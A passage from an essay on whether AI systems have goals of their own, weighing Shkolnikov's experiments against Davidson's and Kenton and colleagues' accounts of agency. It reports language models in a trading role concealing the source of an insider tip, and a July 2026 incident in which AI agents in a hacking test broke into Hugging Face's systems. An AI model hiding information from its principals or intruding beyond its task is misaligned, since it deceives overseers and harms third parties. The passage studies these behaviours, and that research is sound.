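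Shkolnikov then looked at where the aim of concealing the tip came from. Telling Alpha to maximize returns increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits. If Gemma had been pursuing that objective, the instruction should have reduced its preference for concealment when concealment lost the profits, but the preference rose by 3 points. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. These results are exploratory, because the models didn't reliably register what concealment would cost. In a further experiment, giving the models a motive for hiding the source had much less effect than telling them to hide it, which raised concealment by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

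Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and compares this with Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely fits an action and the reason that causes it. None of the experiments could show that an objective was the model's own, because in each case it might have come from the prompt, the training data or the program running the model. Shkolnikov applies the same argument to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shkolnikov considers the incident strong evidence of the agents' abilities and of the risk of losing control of them, but not of agency, because the task had supplied their objective and the surrounding program had kept them working on it.

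This standard is stricter than Davidson's. He asked whether a desire caused an action, not where the desire came from. If a woman wants to be on time because her parents raised her to be punctual, the desire is still hers. If an objective were disqualified because it came from training, no trained system could have one of its own, whatever it did. It seems more useful to ask whether the objective persists when the prompt and the surrounding program change.

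### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt what they do if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The definition doesn't require an agent's goals to have originated in the agent.

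In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. There is ice on the floor, so it goes the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and in the left-hand one with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse chooses to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

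If it chooses left, its chance is only 0.3. But suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that has learned this will choose left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right. This resembles Sehon's test of whether someone would have acted differently if her goal had required it, although Sehon didn't intend his test to be causal.

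Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where we draw its boundaries. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of systems that learn by trial and reward. Once training is over, such a system generally goes on doing what it has learned even if its actions have new effects, so the agent is the training process and not the finished system. That process lies in the past, as do Dretske's structuring causes.

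Language models are harder to classify because they can still receive new information about the effects of their actions after training. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study changed their decisions appropriately when a question changed the payoffs, so they seem to meet the definition in those tasks. But the questions supplied the goals, so a system can meet the definition without having goals of its own. In a similar test in Shkolnikov's trading experiments, the instruction to maximize returns still encouraged concealment even when concealment lost money.

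If a model conceals a tip only because a prompt has given it a certain role, it should stop when the prompt changes. If training has given it an objective that it pursues by whatever means work, changing the role may make little difference, and preventing one form of concealment may lead to another. A model that has merely learned a tactic might keep using it even after it stops working. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to vary the role and the payoffs separately and make sure the model had registered the payoffs, which Shkolnikov's experiments didn't reliably do.
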